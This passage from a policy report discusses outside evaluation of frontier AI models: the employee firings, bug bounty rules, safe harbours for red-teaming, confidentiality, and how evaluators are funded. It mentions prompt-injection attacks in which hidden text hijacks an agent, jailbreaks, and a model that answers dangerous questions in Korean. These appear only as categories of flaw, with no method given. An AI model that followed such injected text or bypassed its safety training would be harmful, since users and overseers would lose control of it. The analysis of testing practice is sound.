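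In a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that OpenAI described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the employees' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

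Outsiders can't tell which account is correct because the deciding evidence is private. Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and the company could enforce the rule more strictly because it already found that employee troublesome.

METR's corrections to Anthropic's risk reports depended on employees answering awkward questions. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If that is true, even a reviewer with a long list of approved contacts will learn less from them. Written rules about what employees may tell reviewers would protect both sides, and reviewers could ask for them before signing.

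### Bounties, flaw reports and legal protection

People can test whatever is public without a company's invitation. In August 2025, OpenAI opened a contest with a $500,000 prize pool to find new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but objected that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or had fixed. She also asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. Participants in such a contest have content authority at most, because the company writes the rules and judges the entries.

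Bug bounty rules can exclude a lot. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports that hidden text can hijack an AI agent, for example, but only if the attack works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would have been borderline. An attack that works once in ten tries wouldn't qualify, even though someone who tried it ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

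The programme also excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI handles some of these, such as those involving biological risks, in private campaigns that researchers have to apply to join. The Korean speaker who found that Larch answers dangerous questions in Korean might therefore have nowhere obvious to report it for a reward.

Uninvited researchers also risk losing their accounts or being sued, since their prompts can look like a criminal's. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, so that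 companies wouldn't choose who tests their systems.

OpenAI already offered something similar for security research. A 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* promises not to take legal action over good-faith work that follows its rules, and waives any parts of the company's terms of use that conflict with them. Researchers must keep their findings secret until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. The policy covers security flaws, so it would be little help to someone who found that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili.

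Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour proposal, but progress since then has been patchy. Later in 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because researchers were hindered mainly by the platforms' own controls, not by that law. In 2025, Longpre and others followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every developer whose models might share the problem. Such a report is useful even if the finder has no credentials, because the developer can usually check it by repeating the prompt.

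### Scale, diversity and the case for secrecy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, argues for legally protecting outside reviewers partly because thousands of people are willing to look for problems, far more than any developer could employ. It adds that these people come from more places and backgrounds than developers' staff, who often have little in common with the people AI harms most.

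The Singapore exercise and the ratings by members of targeted groups give some support to the argument that diverse reviewers do better, at least on tests of bias and abuse. Adding more outside reviewers would help less with a test like Larch's, because they could not find the lost answers without the logs.

Six embedded assessors from one non-profit can see a great deal, but they add neither scale nor much variety. OpenAI wrote that it wants an assessment ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But all four organisations in its first phase are AI research groups, and none of their announced projects calls for a virologist or a health worker.

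Developers have a serious argument for limiting how many people have inside access, because each additional person could leak information. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about training, are commercially sensitive. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six people and 63% with 100.

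Evaluators accept much of this. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. It still disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A community group or a small university department would struggle to match METR's precautions, so security requirements can unintentionally exclude whole kinds of reviewer.

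That argument is a good reason to redact a recipe for a virus or to make reviewers read logs on the company's own machines, but a weak one for withholding the number of refusals in the Larch test, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Trade secrets are a harder case because a detail about training may be both valuable to competitors and essential for judging a risk. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish to protect such secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

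Dividing the material, as in the panel for the biology test, would also let a few insiders work with a much larger group of outsiders. For example, if people in Kenya noticed that a released model's refusals failed in Kiswahili, the insiders could check whether the developer had ever tested the model in that language.

### Who pays

Funding for evaluators grew quickly in 2026, but from a low base. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million.

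Consulting firms have far more funding than METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, nearly three times METR's $71 million. If this funding pattern continues, large firms with other business to protect could soon do most of the evaluation work.

CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who worries that an auditor's business might dry up after an unfavourable report. There are four main proposals for preventing this:

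- *A pooled fund*: Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, want developers to pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The objection is that developers could stop contributing if they disliked the results, and an evaluator who fell out with the fund might have no other client.
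- *A levy*: A law could make the contributions compulsory, so that no developer could withdraw in protest. But legislators would have to agree on who owes how much, and companies abroad might escape it.
- *Public money*: Taxes would end the financial tie to developers altogether. Governments can cut budgets, however, and one that wants its own country's companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing".
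- *Refusing payment from developers*: METR does this for its risk assessments, and Transluce for its OpenAI pilot. But evaluators then need donors, who have priorities of their own, and few individuals can work for months without pay.

A fund or a levy looks most useful for widening participation, because its managers could pay Grace for a week's work or hire a second virologist the developer had never heard of. The managers could also pay for checks on unwilling companies, if the law gave reviewers access. Anthropic has said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

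None of these remedies deals with access. METR takes no fee, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. NPR also reports that METR shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Paying a reviewer from another source will remove only some of the pressure as long as the developer can decide whether that reviewer comes back.
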